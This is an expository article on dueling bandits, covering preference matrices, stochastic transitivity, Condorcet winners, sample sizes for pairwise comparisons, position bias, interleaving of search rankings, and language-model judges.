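# Dueling bandits and the Condorcet winner: learning the best option from noisy pairwise comparisons

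## What a dueling bandit problem is and when it applies

In a dueling bandit problem, a learner looks for the best of several options but can only try them two at a time, and each trial reveals only which of the two won. The outcomes are noisy. The better option wins more often than it loses, but a single trial is only weak evidence of which is better. The standard version dates from 2009, when Yue, Broder and colleagues asked in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* how a search engine could find the best of several ranking methods by observing which results its users preferred. The problem is a type of multi-armed bandit, a family of problems in machine learning, and is easiest to understand as an ordinary bandit with one rule changed.

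### The ordinary bandit

"One-armed bandit" is American slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of them must choose which machine to play with each coin, and sees only that machine's payout. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi recount in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) that Thompson came to this problem in 1933 from clinical trials, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient while still learning which treatment works. Robbins gave the problem its usual mathematical form in 1952. There are K options, called arms, each with its own unknown distribution of rewards between 0 and 1. Each play of an arm yields an independent draw from its distribution.

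The gambler has to balance exploitation (playing the arm that has paid best so far) against exploration (playing other arms in case one of them is better). Regret measures how well a strategy balances the two. If the best arm pays μ* on average, the regret after n plays is n·μ* minus the sum of the average payoffs of the arms played. Suppose one arm pays 0.5 per play on average and another pays 0.3. A gambler who plays the worse arm in 40 of 100 plays has a regret of 40 × 0.2 = 8.

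A well-known family of strategies computes an upper confidence bound for each arm, which is the highest average reward plausible given the data, and plays the arm with the highest bound. An arm's bound can be high because its rewards have been high or because it has been played few times, so the rule combines exploration and exploitation. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that regret after n plays stays within a multiple of ln n, so the average regret per play approaches zero as n grows.

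### The protocol of a duel

A dueling bandit keeps the arms and takes away the rewards. In their place stands a table of win probabilities, the preference matrix, whose entry p(i,j) is the probability that arm i beats arm j. The learner does not know the entries. Each round then runs as follows:

1. The learner picks two arms, i and j. It may pick the same arm twice.
2. The two arms meet in a duel. Arm i wins with probability p(i,j), whatever happened in earlier rounds.
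3. The learner sees which arm won, and nothing else.
4. The round costs the learner something that depends on how good the two arms were. Nobody tells the learner how much.

The duels go on for a fixed number of rounds T, the horizon, or until the learner stops and names a winner.

Letting the learner duel an arm with itself allows it to stop exploring. The result of such a duel is a coin flip and teaches the learner nothing. In the search engine, it means showing users the results of a single ranking method. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes the move as full commitment to one arm. Under the usual loss, it adds no loss if that arm is the best one. Without this option, every round would include at least one inferior arm, and a loss that counts both arms would grow in proportion to T however much the learner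 knew. The option matters less when the goal is only to identify the best arm. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) studies how to find the best of several language models at the lowest cost and treats self-comparisons as inconsequential.

### Why compare instead of score

The motivating case in Yue and colleagues' paper is a search system newly installed on a customer's intranet. The system has K built-in retrieval functions that rank documents differently, and the installer cannot know beforehand which one suits the customer's documents and users. An ordinary bandit algorithm would need a score for every ranking it showed. A companion paper, *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009), explains that there is no reliable way to establish that a set of results has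 a utility of 5.6 to a user, but experiments can establish that one set has more utility to the user than another.

Clicks are a poor score for search results because users tend to click on results near the top of the page whether or not they are relevant. In *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked users' eye movements and compared their clicks with manual judgments of relevance. They found that clicks were informative but biased, which made them hard to interpret as absolute judgments, but that relative preferences inferred from the same clicks were reasonably accurate on average.

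In 2008, Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims compared absolute measures of user behaviour with paired tests. For the paired tests, they mixed the results of two ranking methods into a single list, so that users' clicks would indicate a preference for one method or the other. The blog post *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008) quotes their finding that, with the sample they had collected, none of the absolute measures gave reliable results, while both paired tests gave consistent and mostly significant ones. An absolute measure might still work with far more traffic than a new intranet installation gets. The researchers borrowed the paired design from sensory analysis, where tasters who struggle to grade a flavour on a scale can still say which of two they prefer.

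Language models have since become a large source of such problems. Platforms that rank models show a person two answers to the same query and ask which is better, and Gharat and colleagues base their problem on such data. *Duel-Evolve* (2026) applies the framework on a smaller scale, with candidate answers as the arms and a model's own pairwise judgments as the duels. In *Replicable Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Saha and colleagues (2026) point to the collection of human preferences for training, where the choice of pairs determines the training data. They also note that these judgments are noisy, with labelers in one well-known project agreeing with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

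An ordinary bandit is the better tool when a trustworthy reward is available. The standard example is web advertising, where the advertiser can directly measure the money each advertisement brings in, which is more informative than a win or a loss. A dueling bandit also requires the learner to choose the pairs as it goes, so a fixed archive of past comparisons calls for other methods. The basic version also needs a set of arms small enough to try. For very large or infinite sets, *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) describes the common practice of assuming an underlying reward function, often a linear one, so that a duel between two arms also gives information about untried arms.

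### The loss stays hidden

In an ordinary bandit, the learner observes the reward it receives, but in a dueling bandit it observes only which of two arms won. Suppose arm A is the best of three and beats B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.8. Under the most commonly used loss, a duel between B and C has a loss of (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2, the average of A's two margins over even odds. If B wins, the learner observes only that win. To estimate the loss, it would have to duel A against B and A against C, and it does not yet know that A is the best arm.

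Problems with this structure are called partial monitoring problems. The learner's action and the environment's outcome together determine a loss and a feedback signal, but the learner sees only the signal. For example, a shopkeeper who sets a price learns only whether the customer bought, not the most the customer would have paid.

Gajane and Urvoy (2015), in *Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game*, analyze how much comparison-only feedback limits the learner when every arm has a hidden value of 0 or 1 in each round. The learner earns the average value of the two arms it picks and sees only which value was larger, or that they tied. Every duel is a tie both when all arms are worth 0 and when all are worth 1, but the learner earns 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. It therefore cannot determine its earnings from the feedback. Regret, however, depends only on differences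 in earnings between actions. Switching from the pair (i,k) to the pair (j,k) changes the earnings by half the difference between the values of i and j, and a duel between i and j reveals exactly that difference.

That is enough to put the problem in a favourable class. Partial monitoring problems with finitely many actions and outcomes fall into four groups, in which the best achievable regret is zero or grows like √T (up to logarithmic factors), T^(2/3), or T. Gajane and Urvoy prove that their problem belongs to the √T group, even when the values change arbitrarily from round to round. When the win probabilities stay fixed and the arms are suitably ordered, Yue and colleagues achieve regret that grows like log T.

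### Comparisons that cost different amounts

Well before 2009, computer scientists had studied noisy comparisons, mostly as the problem of finding the largest element of a set when any comparison may be wrong. In 1994, Feige and colleagues gave a tournament method that finds the best of K elements with error probability at most δ. It uses on the order of K·log(1/δ)/ε² comparisons, where ε is the smallest margin by which one element beats an inferior one. Every comparison counts equally in that work, whichever elements are compared.

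For a search engine, the loss from a duel depends on which rankings are compared, because a duel between two bad rankings annoys more users than a duel between two good ones. Yue and colleagues show that a tournament can do very badly under this kind of loss. Suppose the best arm beats three poor arms almost every time, and the poor arms are nearly equal among themselves, with margins of 0.01. A mini-tournament among the three needs on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 duels to find its winner, and nearly every one of those duels carries close to the maximum loss. A few dozen duels against the best arm would have been enough to discard each of them.

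Equal costs are still the right model when someone pays a fixed price per comparison and nobody who sees the results will mind if some are bad. Gharat and colleagues use another rule, where each language model has a known price per query and a duel costs the sum of the two models' prices.

### How many duels it takes to tell two arms apart

Nearly every method for dueling bandits relies on one statistical tool. After n duels between arms i and j, let p̂ be the share that i won. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far p̂ is likely to stray from the true probability p:

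P(|p̂ − p| > c) ≤ 2·exp(−2nc²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen error probability α and solving for c gives

c = √( ln(2/α) / (2n) ).

The interval from p̂ − c to p̂ + c then contains p with probability at least 1 − α, as *Selective Reviews of Bandit Problems in AI via a Statistical View* (2024) sets out for coin tosses. The decision rule in Busa-Fekete and colleagues' survey follows from this. The learner concludes that i beats j if the whole interval lies above 1/2, and that j beats i if it lies below. If the interval contains 1/2, the learner has to keep dueling the two options or leave the comparison undecided.

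If the true win rate is 1/2 + g, where g is the gap, then shrinking the confidence interval's half-width c to the size of g takes a number of duels proportional to 1/g², because c shrinks like 1/√n. A better inequality would improve the constant but not the 1/g² scaling, since the average result of n near-even duels has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). After 100 duels, this standard deviation is about 0.05, so a gap of 0.05 is no larger than the typical random error in the observed win rate.

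When c equals g, the interval lies entirely above 1/2 only about half the time, because p̂ is as likely to fall below its true value as above it. When c is less than g/2, the interval lies entirely above 1/2 with probability at least 1 − α. For α = 0.05, c is less than g/2 when n exceeds 2·ln(40)/g², or about 7.4/g². The table gives the number of duels for two gaps.

| Condition | g = 0.05 | g = 0.2 |
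|---|---|---|
| c down to g, one pair | 738 | 47 |
| c down to g/2, one pair | 2,952 | 185 |
| c down to g/2, all 45 pairs of 10 arms, checked after every duel up to 100,000 | 15,207 | 951 |

The last row is there because the interval is valid only for a number of duels fixed in advance. If a learner checks the interval after every duel and stops once the result looks decisive, each check adds another chance of error. The simple remedy is to split the 5% error allowance over every combination of pair and possible check, here 4.5 million in total. Yue and colleagues do the same when they set the error allowance to 1/(TK²), which brings the duels needed for one pair to the order of log(TK)/g². An allowance 4.5 million times smaller requires only about five times as many duels, whereas a gap four times smaller requires sixteen times as many.

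Deb and colleagues observe that, under a standard model of preferences, a learner with low regret must spend most of its rounds on arms near the top, whose duels are closest to coin flips.

### What to settle before the first duel

- Which arms go into the preference matrix? Do its entries stay fixed for the whole run, and is it safe to assume any pattern among them, such as a ranking?
- What counts as a win? The recording rule has to cover ties and missing answers, and also the chance that an arm does better merely because it appears first.
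- Which arm would be the right answer? The usual choice is the Condorcet winner, an arm that beats every other arm with probability above 1/2. Preferences can run in a circle, and then there may be no such arm.
- What does a round cost? It may depend on both arms shown, or only on the better of the two, or every duel may carry a flat price.
- When do the duels end? A user who wants good results throughout fixes a horizon T, and one who wants a name fixes an error probability δ and stops once the intervals allow it.

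## Writing down the preference matrix and its structure

The preference matrix for K arms is K × K, with p(i,j) in row i and column j, but only some of its entries are free. Every diagonal entry is 1/2, because a duel between an arm and itself is a coin flip. If every duel has exactly one winner and the order of the arms makes no difference, then p(i,j) + p(j,i) = 1. Researchers call this condition complementarity, symmetry or reciprocity, and real comparisons satisfy it only if they are recorded carefully. Under this condition, the entries above the diagonal determine those below it, which leaves K(K−1)/2 unknown probabilities, or 15 for six arms, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred.

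Subtracting 1/2 from every entry gives the gap matrix, with entries Δ(i,j) = p(i,j) − 1/2. Its diagonal is zero, and Δ(j,i) = −Δ(i,j). The sign of a gap shows which arm is better, and its size determines how many duels it takes to find out. A Condorcet winner's row is positive everywhere except on the diagonal.

A matrix meant to describe duels should be filled in from direct comparisons, not from ratings, such as marks out of ten, by counting i as the winner whenever its mark is higher. In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) devised a test of whether two sets of comparisons come from the same matrix. They used it to find a statistically significant difference between the comparisons people made directly and those derived from numeric scores.

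### What an entry measures

An entry of 0.6 can mean that each user picks i over j six times in ten, or that 60% of users always pick i and the other 40% always pick j.

Both readings go back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts with a single observer who compares the same two weights or handwriting samples many times and does not always give the same answer. It then extends the theory to a group whose members each judge every pair once. Thurstone thought this extension was safe for practical purposes, as long as prejudices for or against particular features of the samples did not split the group. Yue and colleagues apply the group reading to search engines, where they interpret regret as the fraction of users who would have preferred the best ranking to the ones shown.

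If every duel goes to a new user chosen at random, no number of duels can distinguish wavering users from a split population, because both produce the same pattern of results. The difference appears when one person judges the same pair repeatedly. If that person never wavers, a hundred answers carry no more information than one, and a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be far too narrow. The meaning of "best" also differs. An arm that wins 60% of duels is a slightly better choice for everybody if users waver, but it is the wrong choice for two users in five if the population is split. In a split population, a change in the mix of users would also change the matrix, even if nobody's taste had changed.

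### Matrices built from hidden scores

The simplest way to tie the entries together is to suppose that each arm has a hidden score and that only the scores determine who wins. In the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, arm i has a positive score s(i), and

p(i,j) = s(i) / (s(i) + s(j)).

With scores of 6, 3 and 2, three arms have the following preference matrix.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
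| Arm 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Arm 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Arm 3 | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.500 |

The pattern is clearer in odds. Arm 1 beats arm 2 at odds of 2 to 1, and arm 2 beats arm 3 at 3 to 2. Multiplying these odds gives 3 to 1, the odds that arm 1 beats arm 3. Someone who knew the first two entries could calculate the third without any duels between arms 1 and 3.

The Gaussian model, also called the Thurstone model, adds noise to the scores. Each time arm i appears, the judge perceives a quality drawn from a normal distribution with mean m(i) and variance 1, and the arm with the higher perceived quality wins. The difference between two such draws has variance 2, so

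p(i,j) = Φ( (m(i) − m(j)) / √2 ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. This corresponds to the simplest of the five cases in Thurstone's paper, which he recommended only for rather coarse measurement. His full law lets some items be more ambiguous than others and lets the two perceptions in a duel influence each other.

Under the Gaussian model, means of 0.967, 0.358 and 0 reproduce the table's entries of 0.667 and 0.600, but p(1,3) is 0.753 instead of 0.750. Detecting that difference would take a very large number of duels. The models differ more when contests are lopsided. If arm 1 beats arm 2 with probability 0.9 and arm 2 beats arm 3 with probability 0.9, arm 3 beats arm 1 in about 1.2% of duels under Bradley-Terry and about 0.5% under the Gaussian model.

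Both are instances of the form p(i,j) = F(u(i) − u(j)), where u(i) is a score and the link function F turns a difference in scores into a probability. F never decreases, and F(t) + F(−t) = 1. For Bradley-Terry, u(i) is the logarithm of s(i) and F is the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Adding the same constant to every u(i) leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a model with K arms has K − 1 free parameters. For six arms, that is 5, compared with 15 for an unrestricted preference matrix. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) describes the matrix of score differences as having rank 2 and discusses models of higher rank, which also allow preferences that no ranking can express.

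### From one score per arm to no structure

Assuming that each arm has a score is a strong assumption. Weaker assumptions don't require scores and limit only how the three pairwise gaps among any three arms relate. Suppose that i beats j and j beats k on average.

- Strong stochastic transitivity requires Δ(i,k) to be at least the larger of Δ(i,j) and Δ(j,k).
- Relaxed stochastic transitivity requires γ·Δ(i,k) to be at least the larger of the two, for some constant γ of 1 or more.
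- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires Δ(i,k) to be at least the smaller of the two.
- A total order requires only that Δ(i,k) is positive, and that no two arms tie.
- The stochastic triangle inequality sets a ceiling instead of a floor: Δ(i,k) is at most Δ(i,j) + Δ(j,k).

Each assumption allows a different range of values for an unmeasured entry. In the table below, arm 1 beats arm 2 with probability 0.55 and arm 2 beats arm 3 with probability 0.60.

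| Assumption | Possible values of p(1,3) |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.647 |
| Gaussian model | 0.648 |
| Strong transitivity and triangle inequality | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Strong transitivity alone | 0.60 to 1 |
| Relaxed transitivity with γ = 1.5 | about 0.567 to 1 |
| Moderate transitivity | 0.55 to 1 |
| Total order | anything above 0.50 |
| A Condorcet winner exists, and it is some fourth arm | 0 to 1 |
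| Complementarity alone | 0 to 1 |

Any hidden-score model satisfies strong transitivity, because F never decreases and, if u(i) ≥ u(j) ≥ u(k), the difference between the outer two scores is at least as large as either inner difference. The triangle inequality also needs a link function that flattens out as the difference grows. The logistic and normal curves both do, so the two standard models satisfy both conditions, but a more unusual link might break the triangle inequality. Busa-Fekete and colleagues give a matrix with gaps of ε, ε and 3ε, which satisfies strong transitivity but not the triangle inequality. Evenly spaced scores would produce this matrix if the link rose steeply enough between a difference of one step and a difference of two.

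Strong transitivity does not imply hidden scores, however. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) show this in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* with an example of four cars. Buyers choose car 1 over car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 over car 4 with probability 5/8, car 1 over car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 2 over car 4 every time. If these choices came from scores, the first two probabilities would imply that u(1) − u(2) is greater than u(3) − u(4). Rearranging, u(1) − u(3) would be greater than u(2) − u(4), so car 1 would beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but it wins less often. The buyers follow a reasonable rule that a single score per car cannot reproduce. They always take a car that goes at least 10 kilometres further on a litre, and otherwise decide mostly on comfort.

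Yue and Joachims (2011), in *Beat the Mean Bandit*, introduced relaxed transitivity for dueling bandits and required it only for triplets that include the best arm. Setting γ = 1 gives the strong condition for those triplets. With finitely many arms in a total order, some value of γ always works, because every gap between the best arm and another is positive. The assumption is therefore informative only when someone can specify a value for γ, which their algorithm needs as an input. Busa-Fekete and colleagues apply the condition to every triplet and put the constant on the other side of the inequality, so a γ of 1.5 in the earlier paper corresponds to about 0.67 in theirs.

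Strong transitivity implies both the relaxed and moderate forms, but neither of those implies the other. If the gap is 0.12 between arms 1 and 2, 0.12 between arms 2 and 3, and 0.10 between arms 1 and 3, the moderate condition fails but the relaxed one holds with γ = 1.2. If the gaps are 0.01, 0.20 and 0.02, in the same order, the moderate condition holds but the relaxed one requires γ to be at least 10. The triangle inequality is independent of these conditions. For example, if arm 1 always beats arm 2, arm 2 always beats arm 3, and arm 1 beats arm 3 only 51% of the time, the triangle inequality holds but moderate transitivity fails badly.

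A total order guarantees a Condorcet winner, the arm at the top, but a Condorcet winner can exist without a total order. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which arm 1 beats each of three other arms with probability 0.6, while those three beat one another in a cycle with probability 0.9. Assuming a Condorcet winner does not restrict the duels among the other arms. If we assume only complementarity, there may be no Condorcet winner, since the cycle can include every arm.

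### Six rankers on arXiv's search engine

A matrix estimated from real clicks shows how well these conditions hold in practice. Yue and Joachims used clicks on mixed result lists to estimate the matrix for six retrieval functions on the full-text search engine of the research paper repository arXiv.org. Komiyama and colleagues reprinted it after adjusting p(2,4) and p(4,2) so that they sum to one. The table gives p(i,j) for the 15 pairs above the diagonal, and the entries below the diagonal follow from p(j,i) = 1 − p(i,j).

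| | j = 2 | j = 3 | j = 4 | j = 5 | j = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| i = 2 | | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| i = 3 | | | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| i = 4 | | | | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| i = 5 | | | | | 0.51 |

Ranker 1 beats every other ranker, so it is the Condorcet winner. Its margins are small, from 0.04 over ranker 4 to 0.11 over rankers 5 and 6.

Ranker 1 beats ranker 2 with probability 0.55, and ranker 2 beats ranker 4 with probability 0.55. Strong transitivity fails because it requires ranker 1 to beat ranker 4 with probability at least 0.55, and the entry is 0.54. Moderate transitivity fails on the same triplet because the gap between rankers 1 and 4, 0.04, is smaller than both of the other gaps. Relaxed transitivity holds for triplets that include ranker 1, with γ = 0.05/0.04 = 1.25. Yue and Joachims needed γ = 1.5 because their unadjusted table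 had a gap of 0.06 between rankers 2 and 4.

Rankers 4 and 6 tie at 0.50, which strictly rules out a total order. The original table has 0.00 for one direction and −0.00 for the other, so ranker 4 may have had a tiny lead that was lost in rounding. The tie also violates relaxed transitivity if the condition has to hold for every triplet, because ranker 4 beats 5, ranker 5 beats 6, and no value of γ can raise a gap of zero to 0.04.

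The matrix that Yue and Joachims report does not satisfy the stochastic triangle inequality, although they write that it does. Ranker 1's gap over ranker 5 is 0.11, but the gaps through ranker 3 add up to only 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. Of the 20 triplets in the adjusted matrix, eight violate the triangle inequality and four violate strong transitivity. The error may do little harm to their theory, which they note extends to a looser inequality that multiplies the sum by a constant. For this matrix the constant would have to be 2.75, because ranker 1's gap over ranker 6 is 0.11 and the gaps through ranker 4 add up to only 0.04.

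The entries are all estimates, so small violations may be noise. If each entry came from n duels, the difference between two entries would have a standard error of about 0.7/√n. The shortfall of 0.01 that breaks strong transitivity for rankers 1, 2 and 4 would reach two standard errors only after about 20,000 duels per pair, and rounding to two decimals could account for nearly all of it. The excess of 0.05 over the triangle inequality for rankers 1, 3 and 5 is more serious, because it would reach two standard errors after about 1,200 duels per pair. Even then, anyone who searches 20 triplets for the worst violation will probably find some large ones by chance.

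Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Yue and Joachims say that real preferences often violate strong transitivity. Shah and colleagues cite a long line of experiments in which hidden-score models fit poorly, but also quote a 1997 analysis that rejected every score formula tested and still found that strong transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". The arXiv matrix does not settle the disagreement, because its clearest violation at the top is so small. Violations are to be expected in some settings. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) observes that choices can be systematically intransitive when the objects have several aspects and different aspects decide different comparisons.

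### Carrying results from one pair to another

Stronger assumptions are useful because a duel between two arms then provides information about other pairs. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) points out that without transitivity, nothing can be inferred about two arms that have never met, and the best estimate of p(i,j) is the share of duels between i and j that i has won.

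Shah and colleagues measured how much each assumption helps in estimating the whole matrix from a single comparison of each pair. Under strong transitivity, the average squared error per entry can fall roughly in proportion to 1/K as the number of arms K grows, which is nearly as fast as under a hidden-score model. Under moderate transitivity, or a ranking with no condition on the size of the gaps, the worst-case error is almost as bad as with no assumption. The estimator that reaches the 1/K rate has to search through all possible orderings of the arms, which limits the practical benefit of strong transitivity. The computationally faster method they tested on such matrices has a guaranteed rate of only about 1/√K.

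The goal in a dueling bandit problem is usually to find one good arm, not to learn the whole preference matrix. Weak structural assumptions do not help much with finding that arm either. Komiyama and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable regret over a long horizon is the same whether the arms are known to have a total order or only a Condorcet winner.

Under strong transitivity, the winner's smallest gap is its gap over the second-ranked arm. That arm is therefore the hardest rival to rule out, and enough duels to separate it from the winner are also enough for every other challenger. On arXiv, however, the closest rival to ranker 1 was ranker 4, not ranker 2. Because the number of duels grows like 1/Δ², separating rankers 1 and 4 takes about 56% more duels than separating rankers 1 and 2.

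The triangle inequality limits how much a learner can lose during a long contest between nearly equal arms. If arms j and k are almost even, their gaps to the best arm must be almost the same, so a learner that cannot tell them apart loses little by choosing the wrong one. Rankers 4 and 6 violate this condition. They tie with each other, yet ranker 1 beats one by 0.04 and the other by 0.11, so a learner that treated them as interchangeable could nearly triple its loss.

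A false score model causes errors of the same kind. If someone skips the duels between rankers 1 and 5 and infers the result from their duels with ranker 3 using the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted probability is 0.56. The measured one is 0.61, so the inferred gap is about half the real one. More data on the other pairs would not fix this. Shah and colleagues prove that some matrices with strong transitivity stay a fixed distance from every hidden-score model, however many arms there are. In their simulations on such matrices, the error of a fitted Thurstone model stopped falling, while the error of a method that did not assume scores continued to fall.

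A false assumption can also lead an algorithm to choose duels poorly. Yue and Joachims simulated up to 500 arms in which every better arm beat every worse one by 0.1, except that each arm below the top one beat the next arm down by 0.13. This violates strong transitivity, with γ = 1.3. Interleaved Filter, an earlier algorithm that relies on strong transitivity, keeps one candidate arm and replaces it when another arm clearly beats it. In this matrix the arm most likely to do so is the one just above, so the candidate can climb the ranking one place at a time. Interleaved Filter's regret grew faster than linearly with the number of arms, while the regret of the algorithm designed for relaxed transitivity grew about linearly. The matrix was built to cause this problem, but it still had a total order and a clear winner, and every gap was within 0.03 of the corresponding gap in a matrix that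 satisfies strong transitivity.

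## Recording comparisons so that the two win probabilities sum to one

Complementarity, the condition that p(i,j) + p(j,i) = 1, can fail if the order in which two arms appear affects which wins, or if some duels end without a winner. Both happen often with real users and judges.

Most algorithms rely on the two win probabilities summing to one when they store results. Komiyama and colleagues, for instance, keep a single count of i's wins over j, whether the learner listed i first or second. If order affects the outcome, that count mixes two different probabilities, in proportions that depend on how often the software listed i first.

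### What the condition makes possible

A win for i is a loss for j, so each duel provides information about two entries of the matrix. There can also be at most one Condorcet winner, because if i and k both qualified, p(i,k) and p(k,i) would both exceed 1/2 and sum to more than 1.

Elimination methods use the less obvious fact that at least half of the entries in any gap matrix are zero or negative, because every positive gap has a negative counterpart across the diagonal. This remains true after some arms have dropped out. With 16 arms, at least 120 of the 240 off-diagonal entries are zero or negative. If only three arms had four or more such entries in their rows, those three rows could hold at most 45 and the other 13 rows at most 39, for a total of 84, which is too few. So at least four arms must each fail to beat four or more others. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) prove in *The Sampling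 Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* that, in general, at least a quarter of the arms each fail to beat at least a quarter of the arms.

The method scores the remaining arms in each round and drops the lowest-scoring eighth. Part of the score estimates a value between the 12.5th and 25th percentiles of the arm's gaps. This value is positive for the Condorcet winner, because all its gaps are positive, but zero or negative for at least a quarter of the arms, so there are always enough weaker arms to fill the bottom eighth.

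### When the first position has an advantage

Suppose a logistic model describes the duels and arm i has a score advantage of 0.4 over arm j. Without any order effect, i wins 60% of duels. If whichever arm appears first gets a score bonus of 1, the first of two equal arms wins 73% of the time.

If i always appears second, it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^0.6), or about 35%, and looks like the worse arm. More data strengthens this wrong conclusion. With a 5% error allowance and a confidence interval whose half-width is half the gap, about 350 duels are enough to conclude that j is better. Without the bias, about 760 duels would be needed to conclude that i is better. A fixed display order can easily arise in a dueling bandit, because many algorithms choose a favourite and then a challenger, and a program that displays them in that order always gives the favourite the advantage of appearing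 first.

Keeping a separate entry for each order does not by itself make the two win probabilities sum to one. If arm i wins 80% of the duels in which it comes first, and arm j wins 65% of those in which j comes first, the two entries sum to 1.45. If these were the only two arms, both would look like Condorcet winners.

The usual remedy is to toss a coin before each duel to decide the order. Write d for i's score advantage, b for the bonus and F for the link function. Then

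p(i,j) = ½·F(d + b) + ½·F(d − b).

Because F(t) + F(−t) = 1, the same formula with −d in place of d gives p(j,i) = 1 − p(i,j), so complementarity holds again. The gap is

Δ(i,j) = ½·[F(b + d) − F(b − d)].

The gap is half the rise of F between b − d and b + d. F is increasing, so the gap is positive exactly when d is positive, however large the bonus. The logistic curve is steepest at zero and flattens on either side, so the gap shrinks as the bonus grows. The table shows this for d = 0.4, with the same error allowance as before.

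| Bonus | First of two equal arms wins | i wins if always second | i wins in random order | Duels needed in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 760 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 47.5% | 59.3% | 850 |
| 1 | 73% | 35.4% | 57.8% | 1,200 |
| 2 | 88% | 16.8% | 54.2% | 4,100 |
| 3 | 95% | 6.9% | 51.8% | 21,700 |

With a bonus of 1, randomising the order requires about 59% more duels than an unbiased comparison. With a bonus of 3, it requires almost 29 times as many. Using each order exactly half the time works somewhat better than choosing the order by coin flip, because it removes the random variation in how often i comes first. In the example with a bonus of 1, this reduces the variance of i's observed win rate by about a fifth.

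When the order is random, the averaged probability still depends only on the difference in scores and still increases with it, so strong transitivity holds. However, the stochastic triangle inequality may fail. With a bonus of 3, score advantages of 1 and 2 produce gaps of 0.05 and 0.13. The second gap is more than twice the first, so three options whose scores are spaced 1 apart violate the inequality.

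Random order is guaranteed to preserve the sign of the gap only if every arm gets the same bonus from the first position. If j gains more from it than i does, random order favours j whenever the difference between their bonuses exceeds 2d, which is 0.8 in the example.

An alternative is to estimate the bonus and subtract it. *DIAL* (2026), a method for combining language-model judges with human preferences, draws on a 1977 extension of the Bradley-Terry model that includes an order effect. In the example, i's log-odds of winning are 1.4 when it comes first and −0.6 when it comes second. Their average, 0.4, is i's true advantage, and half their difference, 1, is the bonus. This works only if the data include both orders. If i always came second, a win rate of 35% would fit an advantage of 0.4 with a bonus of 1 just as well as a disadvantage of 0.6 with no bonus.

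### Interleaving two search rankings

A search engine cannot put one ranking above another on the page without giving it an advantage, so it mixes the two into a single list. Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *Taking the Counterfactual Online*, describe the steps of a common method, team-draft interleaving:

1. A coin toss decides which ranker goes first.
2. The program adds that ranker's highest result that is not yet on the list, and then does the same for the other ranker.
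3. It repeats both steps, with a new coin toss each time, until the list is full.
4. Each click counts for the ranker that supplied the result, and the ranker with more clicks wins the duel.

*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) describes a production system of this kind, in which each ranker has the same chance of going first and therefore of filling any given position. Users' habit of clicking near the top then helps both rankers equally often.

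The better ranker may not win even when positions are balanced. Suppose ranker A orders three results x, y, z and ranker B orders them y, z, x, and the user wants only z. B is better because it puts z second instead of third. But in the mixed list, x and y always fill the first two places, one from each ranker, and a coin toss decides which ranker supplies z. Each ranker gets the click half the time, so the measured gap is zero.

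Oosterhuis and de Rijke prove that, under each of three interleaving methods, the ranker with fewer expected clicks can win on average. They also simulated 1,000 comparisons between rankers using two industry datasets. The interleaving methods settled on the wrong ranker in at least 2.2% of cases, and were unreliable when the rankers' click rates differed by about 1% or less. Choosing the wrong one of two such similar rankers loses few clicks, but a learner that must name the single best ranker may face these close comparisons at the end.

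The six-ranker arXiv matrix came from interleaving experiments, and the published version did not satisfy complementarity. Yue and Joachims list a gap of 0.06 for ranker 2 over ranker 4 but −0.04 for ranker 4 over ranker 2, so the two win probabilities, 0.56 and 0.46, sum to 1.02. Komiyama and colleagues replaced 0.56 with (0.56 − 0.46 + 1)/2 = 0.55 and 0.46 with 0.45.

An order effect would probably have disturbed more than one pair, so a copying error is more likely. If one of the two printed gaps is correct, the average of 0.05 is off by 0.01 either way. Ranker 1 is still the Condorcet winner, but the number of duels needed to separate rankers 2 and 4 depends on which gap is correct, since a gap of 0.04 requires 2.25 times as many duels as a gap of 0.06.

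### Language models as judges

Position bias varies greatly among language models that judge pairs of answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) showed 21 models the same pairs in both orders and measured how far one position's share of wins was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. One position therefore won about 69% of Qwen's verdicts, close to the 73% that a bonus of 1 gives between equal arms. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which might have changed the results.

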